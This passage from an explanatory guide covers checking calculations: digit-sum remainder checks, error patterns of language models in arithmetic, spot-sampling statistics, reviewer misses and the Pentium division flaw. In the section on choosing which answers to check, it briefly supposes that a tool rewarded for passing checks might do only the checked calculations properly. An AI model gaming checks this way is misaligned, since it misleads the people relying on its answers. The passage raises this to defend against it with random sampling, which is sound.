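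An error gets past both checks only if it is a multiple of 99, which happens one time in 99 for unrelated errors. The user can run both checks at once by splitting the numbers into pairs of digits and adding the pairs, since 100 is one more than 99. For 4,837 this gives 48 + 37 = 85. For 7,629 it gives 76 + 29 = 105, and then 1 + 05 = 6. The product of 85 and 6 is 510, which gives 5 + 10 = 15. The answer, 36,901,473, gives 36 + 90 + 14 + 73 = 213, and then 2 + 13 = 15, the same result.

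### Some wrong answers

The simplest error, a single wrong digit, changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 times a power of ten. Casting out nines misses this error only if a 0 has become a 9 or a 9 has become a 0, and casting out elevens never misses it.

Swapping two neighbouring digits is a common copying mistake, and casting out nines never catches it, because the digits still have the same sum. The Math Doctors' *Casting Out Nines* gives the example of 7,675 in place of 7,765. In the running example, 36,910,473 has its 0 and 1 swapped. It is too big by 9,000, which is a multiple of 9 but not of 11. Its alternating sum is −5, which leaves a remainder of 6 instead of 4, so it fails the elevens check. Casting out elevens catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits.

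But it misses swaps between digits two places apart, because these always change the answer by a multiple of 99. In 36,907,413, for example, the 1 and the 7 have changed places.

The answer 36,902,463 is within the bounds but too big by 990, the smallest error that passes the last-digit, nines and elevens checks together. To catch it, the user needs another modulus, such as 7. Because 7 has no simple digit-sum rule, the user has to divide. Since 4,837 is 7 × 691, the correct answer must be a multiple of 7, but 36,902,463 leaves a remainder of 3.

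The table shows these answers and two others. One is the answer with one binary digit flipped. The other comes from long multiplication in which somebody writes the product 4,837 × 600 one place too far to the right and so adds 290,220 instead of 2,902,200.

| Wrong answer | Error | Bounds | Last digit | Nines | Elevens | Sevens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,901,573 | +100 | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
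| 36,910,473 | +9,000 | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| 36,902,463 | +990 | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 36,897,377 | −4,096 | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 34,289,493 | −2,611,980 | fails | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The last row shows why remainder checks do not replace bounds. Shifting a number's digits one place multiplies or divides it by 10, and 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so casting out nines cannot detect the shift. O'Reilly's *Hack #38. Calculate Mental Checksums* makes the same point about misplaced decimal points.

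Of the 90 million eight-digit numbers, 1,262 pass the bounds, last-digit, nines and elevens checks, and 180 of those also pass the sevens check. The user can therefore rule out nearly every wrong answer but can't tell which of the remaining 180 is right. MathPages puts the chance of a random error passing both the last-digit and nines checks at about 1 in 90, and adding the elevens check lowers this to 1 in 990.

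These figures assume that the errors are unrelated to the modulus. Real tools make some errors much more often than others, which is one reason to choose the modulus at random. With a fixed modulus, the user needs to know what kinds of error the tool makes.

### How language models go wrong in addition

Bie and colleagues, who work at Google, tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, all of which now have successors. They gave each model 10,000 sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Wrong carries and misaligned numbers explained more than half of every model's errors, including 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

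A single wrong carry makes one digit too high or too low by 1, which changes the answer by a power of ten. No power of ten is a multiple of 7, 9 or 11, so a remainder check with any of these numbers catches the error. Bounds usually miss it, because a carry in the middle of a 20-digit sum barely changes its size. Checking the last digit also misses it, because no carry goes into the last column.

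*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why models get carries wrong. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. They calculated how much each column receives from the columns to its right, before rounding down to a whole carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the hundreds column receives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The model made most of its errors where this amount was close to a whole number.

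Wen and colleagues explain this by supposing that the model estimates the amount with a random error, typically about 0.05, and then rounds down. Under their formula, the carry is wrong about 42% of the time when the true amount is 0.01 above a whole number, 2% of the time when it is 0.1 above, and almost never when it is halfway between two whole numbers. The formula fitted the observed errors fairly well.

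A carry slip could get past casting out nines in one way. These models write an answer from left to right, so a model may already have written one digit when it wrongly adds a carry to the next. If that turns a 9 into a 0, the answer is out by 9 times a power of ten, which the check cannot detect. Wen and colleagues found that nearly all errors were shifts of one, and argue that this is because the model represents 0 and 9 as far apart.

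Two wrong carries in the same sum are harder to catch. If one makes a digit too high and the other makes a digit too low, the sum of the digits does not change, so casting out nines misses the error. If the two digits are also an even number of places apart, casting out elevens misses it too. The error of 990 is an example, since 990 = 1,000 − 10.

Such pairs should be fairly rare. Bie and colleagues report that a carry can easily go wrong in about 20% of columns, so a 100-digit sum has about twenty such columns. If each goes wrong independently 1% of the time, about 9% of the wrong sums contain two or more slips. Roughly half of those pairs would pass the nines check, and about a quarter would pass both checks, or around 2% of all wrong sums. These estimates are rough because Bie and colleagues classified an answer by its first wrong digit, and other kinds of error could follow it.

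Misaligned numbers need a different check, because casting out nines never catches a fully misaligned sum. Shifting a number to the left doesn't change its remainder when divided by 9. Bie and colleagues use 555,555 + 123,456 as an example. The correct answer is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006. The digits of both answers reduce to 6.

Casting out elevens also misses any shift by an even number of places. It catches a shift by an odd number of places unless the shifted number is a multiple of 11. In this example, 555,555 is 11 × 50,505, so the wrong answer passes that check, and it passes the sevens check too. But the two numbers are less than 600,000 and 200,000, so their sum must be less than 800,000, and 5,679,006 is too big.

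In practice, few answers are misaligned all the way through, because models tend to make further errors as they go along. Bie and colleagues therefore counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum. Casting out nines has a good chance of catching the further errors, and bounds still catch the wrong beginning. In the example, an answer of 567,900 would have the right number of digits but would be too small, because the sum must be at least 500,000 + 100,000.

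Some models also produced answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, occasionally with thousands of digits. Counting the digits is enough to reject these answers. For cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro miscopied the result of its own code, casting out elevens is a better check than casting out nines because it also catches swaps of neighbouring digits.

### How language models go wrong in multiplication

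The middle digits of a product are the hardest to calculate. The last digit of 4,837 × 7,629 depends only on 7 × 9, but the thousands column is the sum of 4 × 9, 8 × 2, 3 × 6 and 7 × 7, which is 119, plus any carries from the right. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained small models to multiply two four-digit numbers and found that they learned the outer digits of the product first and the middle ones last. Without separators between the digits of the numbers, the models never learned the middle ones. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found much the same with standard training, and making the model larger did not help.

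In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B also got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%. Checking bounds and the last digit is nearly useless with a tool like this, because it usually gets those parts of the answer right. A remainder check depends on the middle digits as much as on the others.

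The evidence on last digits is mixed. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that models often got the first digit of a product right and the last digit wrong when they had to answer without intermediate steps. On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of only 0.13, so the last-digit check would have caught many of its errors. The results may differ between studies because some of the models with good last digits had been trained specifically on multiplication. A user who does not know how a tool was trained should not count on either pattern.

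Bolton and colleagues looked more closely at the wrong digits. They gave five small models (Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B) multiplication problems ranging from one digit by one to three digits by four. The models had to answer straight away.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The digit was therefore usually out by 2, 4, 6 or 8, which puts the answer out by 20, 40, 60 or 80 if the other digits are correct. Casting out nines catches all of these errors because none is a multiple of 9. They are all multiples of 4, however, so a remainder check with a modulus of 4 would miss them. Two of the other models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Llama and Gemma did not show it.

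In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits, respectively, were off by one. If an error like this is the only one in an answer, it changes the answer by a power of ten, so casting out nines catches it too. Bolton and colleagues also tried to fit Wen and colleagues' carry formula to their own two-digit products, but it predicted the errors worse than a flat line. Multiplication probably involves too many overlapping steps for a simple model of carries to work.

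*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes an error that a user might easily miss. Asked for 62 × 79, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but then added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. The wrong answer passes the checks on size and last digit, since it lies between 60 × 70 = 4,200 and 70 × 80 = 5,600 and ends in 8. Casting out nines reveals the error. The digits of 62 reduce to 8 and those of 79 to 7, and 8 × 7 = 56 reduces to 2, but the digits of 4,858 reduce to 7.

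*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) classified the errors that two small models made in four-digit multiplication. The models carried wrongly, got single digits wrong, and sometimes got two neighbouring digits wrong. If only two neighbouring digits are wrong, checking the remainders after division by 9 and by 11 catches the error unless 00 has become 99 or 99 has become 00.

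These checks can make even a poor tool fairly useful. Qwen3.5-2B got 43.6% of its answers wrong. If its errors were unrelated to the modulus, about 8% of the answers that passed casting out nines would be wrong, and also casting out elevens would reduce that to about 0.8%. The patterns above suggest that casting out nines alone might do somewhat better, but nobody in these studies ran the check on the models' actual answers. The user would also need another way to replace the answers that failed, which would be nearly half of them.

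### Newer models and longer numbers

How often a model makes such errors depends on the size of the problem and on how much working the model does. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two numbers by how many of those digits are not zero. For 4,837 × 7,629, this gives 8 × 8 = 64. The accuracy of the tested models, which came from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family, fell sharply as this score rose, often to nearly zero above 100. Multiplying two six-digit numbers can score as high as 144, so a user already has reason to be suspicious of a model's answer.

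Working through a problem step by step helps models a lot. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on numbers of up to 15 digits. All were excellent at addition, but only those that wrote out long chains of reasoning did well at multiplication. These models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, on a single calculation.

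The most recent models do better still. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, and 100 sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits. With reasoning at a high setting, all three got every product right, as well as every sum of numbers with up to 100 digits. On the 40 sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits, GPT-6.1 Sol made 3 errors, Claude Opus 5.5 made 4 and Gemini 4 Argon made 13.

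Nine of Gemini's errors were easy to notice because the model ran out of tokens before it finished. The other two models' errors were complete answers that looked like correct ones, with from 1 to 637 digits wrong. A single wrong digit among a thousand is hard to spot by reading, but casting out elevens will always catch it.

Remainder checks save the least work on long additions. To check a product of two 20-digit numbers by casting out nines, the user adds up about 80 digits instead of doing 400 single-digit multiplications. But checking a sum of two 1,000-digit numbers means going through about 3,000 digits, compared with 2,000 for the addition itself. The check is still easier to do without mistakes, because the user can add the digits in any order and skip every 9. But few people would go through 3,000 digits by hand when an ordinary computer program can add the two numbers exactly.

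## Spot-checking a sample of answers

The bookkeeper in the first section would need 333 hours to recalculate 10,000 products, but only ten hours to recalculate 300 of them. A spot check means picking a few answers from many and verifying each one in full. The bookkeeper can then work out roughly how many of the other 9,700 answers could be wrong, but not which ones.

### What a clean sample shows

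Suppose a share *p* of a tool's answers is wrong. An answer picked at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* answers picked independently are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the answers are wrong, a user who checks 50 has about a 60% chance of finding no errors. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the user needs to check 299 answers, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. The table gives the number of checks needed for other error rates, and for a checker who overlooks half of the errors in the sample.

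| Share of answers wrong | Checks needed | Checks needed if the checker overlooks half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula can also give an upper limit on the error rate. If a user has checked *n* answers and found no errors, the limit is the rate *p* at which a sample of that size would have no errors 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After finding no errors in 300 answers, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%. One wrong answer among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

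Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and recommends it to surgeons. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The rule is a good approximation even for small samples. After 20 checks that find no errors, it puts the upper limit on the error rate at 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

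"95% confident" here means that a higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* depends on what the user already knew. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But somebody who already expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one could reasonably put the limit at 0.11%. Users have similar background knowledge about pocket calculators, but they have much less about a language model working on an unfamiliar kind of problem, so 3/*n* is a sensible limit to use for the model.

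### Finding errors in a fixed batch

Often the user cares only about one batch of answers. Suppose a batch of 1,000 contains 5 wrong answers and the user checks 50 different ones at random. The first wrong answer is outside the sample with probability 950/1,000. If it is, the second is outside with probability 949/999, and so on. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is

(950 × 949 × 948 × 947 × 946) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.77.

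Suppose five answers in a batch of 1,000 are wrong and the user checks 50 at random. The user will find no errors about 77% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, they would have to check 450 answers, and if only one answer in the batch were wrong, they would have to check 950. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare errors, but it quickly exposes a tool that is often wrong. Ten random answers from Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that got 43.6% of its multiplications wrong, would include at least one mistake 99.7% of the time.

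### Checkers who overlook errors

If the checker notices only a share *s* of the wrong answers in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, and the rule of three becomes 3/(*ns*). A checker who notices half the errors has to check about twice as many answers to reach the same bound.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured something close to *s* for software. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to produce six short functions with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, test it and question the agent. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the faulty code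 at 4 or 5 out of 5. At that catch rate, a user would need about 760 checks instead of 299 for a 95% chance of noticing a 1% error rate.

The formula treats *s* as fixed, but people overlook a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this effect on 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work, where only about 1% of cases had cancer even with these additions. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic.

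The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since the second was obviously an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should have been more careful with what they took to be real patients. Laboratory studies show the same effect. In a simulated baggage search cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

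There are at least two explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were about as good at telling targets from non-targets when targets were rare, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, though probably somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts. Telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger, perhaps because the feedback mostly confirmed that nothing was there. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave no feedback but regularly asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about the task. They attribute most of the effect to people whose attention had drifted.

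This matters less for a bookkeeper who recalculates each product before looking at the tool's answer, because the bookkeeper then only has to see whether the two numbers match. Someone who looks at the tool's answer and asks whether it seems right is much more like a radiologist looking for a tumour. Even then, the extra work may be manageable. If the catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, as it did in the hospital, the user would need about a quarter more checks.

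One remedy is to plant known errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. When they added 50 displays with a known target and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mostly for the kind that appeared more often in the added displays. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

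A supervisor could likewise put some wrong products into the bookkeeper's list, and the share the bookkeeper found would also give an estimate of *s*. The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's own, such as a single wrong carry, because a misplaced decimal point is much easier to spot.

A second person can also check the same answers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But adding checkers does not always help if they decide by majority. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling more people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in one where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them. In arithmetic, it is better to recalculate whenever even one checker objects, since a false alarm wastes only a couple of minutes.

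### Monitoring a reliable tool

People also check less well after a tool has worked properly for a while. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that after about 20 minutes, operators were substantially worse at detecting an automated system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. But when watching the system was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices show this complacency, and that simple practice does not cure it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

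A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure. Setting aside time only for spot checks is safer than relying on users to stay alert while they work.

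### Choosing which answers to check

The formulas assume that the user picks at random from the answers they care about. Suppose 100 of the bookkeeper's 10,000 products are wrong, all in rows 4,001 to 4,100, because the tool mishandles one supplier's prices. Checking the first 299 rows will find none of these errors, but checking 299 rows chosen at random will find at least one about 95% of the time, wherever the errors are.

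Even a random sample of this month's answers may be a poor guide to next month's. Excel 2007's display fault affected only twelve results, and the division fault in Intel's Pentium processor affected only rare pairs of numbers. A user whose work had not involved such numbers could have checked thousands of answers without finding an error, then met the fault as soon as the work changed.

A language model's answers can also change when the company updates the model or the user rewords a request. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested several models on products of increasingly large whole numbers, using five wordings of the same request. Qwen2.5-14B made its first mistake on a product involving 27 with one wording and 44 with another. A spot check that uses one wording may therefore not show how accurate the tool is with a different one.

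Easy test cases make a tool look better than it is. In Sato's tests, Qwen2.5-7B and the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B did almost equally well on numbers up to 20. On numbers up to 99, the smaller model got 6.8% of products wrong and the larger one 1.4%.

A tool might also be able to tell which answers somebody will check. If training has rewarded it for passing checks, it may do only those calculations properly. The user can prevent this by waiting until all the answers are final and then drawing the sample with dice or a random number generator. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a random sample of 50 drawn this way will miss all five wrong answers 77% of the time, whether the errors came from a faulty circuit or from a tool that had learned to exploit its checks. The next batch needs a new sample, because the tool may behave differently if the checks stop.

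Users can make better use of their time by dividing the answers into groups and sampling each group separately, which statisticians call stratifying. Language models get long products wrong more often than short ones. Suppose the spreadsheet has 9,000 short products, all correct, and 1,000 long ones, of which 20 are wrong. A random sample of 300 of all the products has a 54% chance of containing no errors. If the user instead checks 250 long products and 50 short ones, that chance falls to 0.3%. But with only 50 short products checked, finding no errors among them shows only that their error rate is probably below 6%. The user must also weight each group by its size when estimating the overall error rate, or the heavily sampled long products will make the estimate too high.

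Answers with higher stakes also need more checking. If the 20 largest invoices account for half the money, the bookkeeper should verify all of them and sample the rest. For AI research, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick an important piece of work and require the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they had fixed the problem. The prospect of an audit might also make people more careful with work that nobody audits. But because the auditors would not choose at random, good results would not show how well people understood the rest of the work.

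### Testing every problem up to a limit

A sample can easily miss a weakness that affects only a few inputs. Sato instead tests every problem up to a certain size. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest *n* for which a model correctly answers every problem of size *n* or smaller. For multiplication, size means the larger of the two numbers. Sato keeps the model and the wording of the request fixed, takes the model's most likely answer each time, and tests problems in order of size until the model gets one wrong.

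Sato told GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, to answer with only the number. It got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. Its horizon for multiplication is therefore 126. (Casting out nines catches this error.)

The horizon can show differences between models that an accuracy score does not. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. This difference is not very reliable, though, because a single wrong answer determines a horizon. With another wording, the smaller model's horizon rose to 46 and the larger one's fell to 40. Sato acknowledges this instability and recommends that users in safety-critical work try several wordings and rely on the lowest result. Even then, the model may make mistakes within its horizon when the same product comes up in the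 middle of a longer task.

The work needed for exhaustive testing also grows very quickly as the numbers get longer. There are about 10,000 products of two numbers up to 99, but about 100 million of two numbers up to 9,999, and every further digit multiplies the total by 100. Sato's methods make the test at most about ten times faster, which is not enough to add even one digit.

The three newer models in Mohsenvand's tests got all 120 products right. But these products were a sample, so by the rule of three, each model's error rate on problems of that kind could still be as high as 2.5%. The result does not establish a horizon either, because a model could get all 120 right and still fail on some other product of two three-digit numbers. A model that uses a calculator might have no horizon, but Sato points out that it may not use the calculator when the numbers are small.

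### The error rate and the answer in hand

If a tool gets 1% of its answers wrong, a user can reasonably conclude that the answer on the screen is 99% likely to be right, but only if they know nothing else about that answer.

Winkler and colleagues describe an experimental blood test for certain genetic disorders that was given to Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. The test had given about 13,000 negative results, all correct, before hers came back positive. They estimated that it would give a false positive for one healthy baby in 14,000. But only about one baby in 250,000 had the disorder, so among 250,000 babies there would be about 18 false positives and one true one. Despite the test's record, Casey's result was therefore probably wrong, and the chance that she had the disorder was only about 5%.

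In arithmetic, a user can often learn more about a particular answer from a quick test, such as casting out elevens, than from checking a sample of other answers. If the user applies the test correctly and the answer fails, the answer is wrong, however good the tool's record. If the answer passes, and the tool's errors have nothing to do with the number 11, the chance that it is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.09%. To establish an error rate that low by sampling alone, the user would have to verify about 3,300 answers without finding a mistake.

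## Comparing the answer with a second computation

A user can also do the calculation again in a different way and see whether the two answers match. The second answer might come from another machine, another program or the same tool given the question in another form. In 1994 a comparison like this exposed a fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which had already shipped in millions of computers.

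### The missing table entries

The Pentium, which Intel released in 1993, could divide twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486, because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one. It looked up each part of the answer in a table, using the leading digits of the divisor and of the amount still to be divided. The table could supply −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The negative values let the processor correct an earlier value that was slightly too high, much as 3 tens followed by −1 makes 29.

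The later steps of the Pentium's division could correct a value from the table only if it was nearly right. Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large to correct. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, the correct answer is 1.33382045, but the chip gave 1.33373907, which looks plausible but is wrong from the fifth digit on.

Intel said that a script had left out the five entries when it copied the table onto the chip. *Intel's $475 million error*, which reconstructs the table by examining the chip's circuits under a microscope, finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. It argues that somebody drew the table's upper boundary in the wrong place, because the missing entries are exactly where that mistake would leave them. Pratt (1995) had suspected the same mistake in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*.

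### How a wrong count of primes exposed the fault

Thomas Nicely's *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011) recounts, with dates, how he discovered the flaw. Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was counting prime numbers up to very large limits and summing the reciprocals of twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. Nobody knew the answers, so as a check his program also calculated some figures that other people had already published. On 13 June 1994 he found that its count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published one.

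Nicely blamed his own program and spent the summer searching about 3,000 lines of code. He found that the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, produced faulty instructions with certain settings. This seemed to explain the problem, but on 4 October, with the revised program running, he noticed that a Pentium and a 486 gave different sums for the reciprocals. The difference was far too large to come from rounding. He repeatedly halved the range of numbers until he had traced the error to a single pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443.

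His program should have caught this because it already calculated every reciprocal twice, once with the processor's floating-point unit (the circuits that handle decimals) and once with whole-number arithmetic to many more digits. But the borrowed code for the second method also relied slightly on the floating-point unit, so both results were wrong, and the difference between them was small enough to pass for rounding error.

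Nicely still had to find out which part of the computer was at fault, so he changed one part at a time.

| October 1994 | What he tried | Result | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A second Pentium with another maker's motherboard | Same error | Not the motherboard |
| 18 | Another programming language and a spreadsheet | Same error | Not the compiler |
| 18 | The first Pentium with its floating-point unit switched off | No error | The floating-point unit |
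| 21 | A 486 with the same type of internal data connection | No error | Not the connection |
| 22 | A third Pentium, on display in an office-supply shop | Same error | A fault in Pentiums generally |

He had called Intel by 24 October, but by 30 October Intel had only informally acknowledged that its staff could reproduce the error. That day he emailed about a dozen journalists and programmers. The news spread online and reached the trade press on 7 November and CNN two weeks later.

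Intel had found the fault in its own tests that summer and corrected the design without telling customers. It now offered new chips only to people who could show that they needed them. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and on 20 December Intel gave in and offered a replacement to anyone who asked. In its announcement, Intel (1994) apologised for a policy that had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" but still called the fault "an extremely minor technical problem". Intel's *1994 Annual Report* puts the charge for replacements and scrapped chips at $475 million. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Affair* suggests that Intel spent much less, because relatively few people asked for a new chip.

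### One failure in nine billion

Intel estimated that about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers would give a wrong result. Calculations by Pratt and Nicely support this. Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, built a model of the Pentium's divider and also got one in nine billion for numbers of the usual precision. Nicely's estimate for a longer number format was roughly 3 × 10³⁷ faulty pairs out of 2.28 × 10⁴⁷, or about one in 7.6 billion.

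A tester needs about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since the formula for spot checks gives about three times nine billion. At the 1,000 divisions a day that Intel assumed for a spreadsheet user, this would take about 74,000 years. But Pratt calculates that a Pentium could do nine billion divisions in 75 minutes, so a machine that did nothing else would finish in less than four hours. Coe reports in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* that a programmer named Andreas Kaiser ran a similar test after the news was out. In about a day he calculated the reciprocals of 25 billion random numbers and found 23 errors. That is nearly one in a billion, so reciprocals evidently failed more often than other divisions.

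Random testing could also catch errors that more careful methods missed. Pratt points out that engineers often design tests to exercise every part of a circuit that data can reach. An engineer who believed that no division could reach the five empty entries would not have written a test for them, but random numbers might have reached them anyway.

The tester still needs some way to recognise a wrong quotient. One way is to compare it with the answer from a 486. Another is to multiply the quotient by the divisor and see whether the result matches the original number. This works even on the faulty machine, because the fault did not affect multiplication. The Pentium's answer to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, multiplied by 3,145,727, comes to 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. Blum and Wasserman later proposed building such checks into processors.

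### Intel and its critics

Intel concluded from the error rate of one in nine billion divisions that an average spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. (Nine billion divisions at 1,000 a day take about 24,600 years, but the difference hardly matters.) Intel's critics objected mainly to the assumption that people divide random numbers.

IBM Research (1994) gave the example of 4.1 − 1.1. A computer cannot store either number exactly in binary, so the result comes out very slightly below 3. Its binary form ends in a long string of ones, and divisors like this could lead the Pentium to an empty entry. IBM estimated that ordinary sums with dollars and cents produce such a divisor about once in 1,000 times, and that one number in 100,000 gives a wrong answer when divided by it. Multiplying the two gives one error in 100 million divisions, which a user doing 4.2 million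 divisions a day would meet every 24 days.

Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, accepts that the numbers people use in practice are not random but rejects IBM's conclusion. IBM's figure of 4.2 million divisions assumes that a spreadsheet recalculates continuously for 15 minutes a day. Most of those divisions would be repeats, and the Pentium would always get a division right if it had got it right once. Gwennap adds that more than 80% of the errors affected only digits beyond the sixth, and that IBM sold a competing processor.

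Pratt, who was not selling chips, found that the error rate could vary enormously. He started with the number 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results at random. The Pentium made 12 errors in about 50 million divisions, or about one in four million. When he instead subtracted a millionth from whole numbers up to 100 and divided the results by one another, about one answer in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. For example, the Pentium gave 0.333329 for 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999 instead of 0.33333329. Edelman (1997) thought it might well be infeasible to work out the risk to users as a whole.

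Experience mostly supports Intel. Nicely notes that the Pentium had been on sale for over a year, with roughly a million users, before anyone reported the error. He admits that users may also have been careless, and *The Pentium Problem* records the complaint that nobody could know whether they had been affected without repeating their work on other computers. Two further observations are better evidence. MathWorks released a version of its mathematical software, MATLAB, that gave a warning whenever the fault occurred, and the few dozen customers who requested it reported no warnings except those they had deliberately caused. Nicely's college left two faulty machines in public use for five years and offered a reward, which nobody claimed, to anyone who met the error in genuine work.

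Intel was probably right that the flaw would harm few people, but a particular user could learn very little from an average over random numbers. Somebody whose work kept producing divisors just below 3 faced a very different risk from somebody who divided whole numbers. Users could have learned more by comparing a few of their own results with those from a 486, though only about errors common enough to appear in a small sample.

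### What agreement proves

If two tools give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, because both tools may have made the same mistake. For example, two Pentiums with the same division flaw would both have given the incorrect result 1.33373907.

Suppose that two tools are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The probability that both are wrong is

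*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

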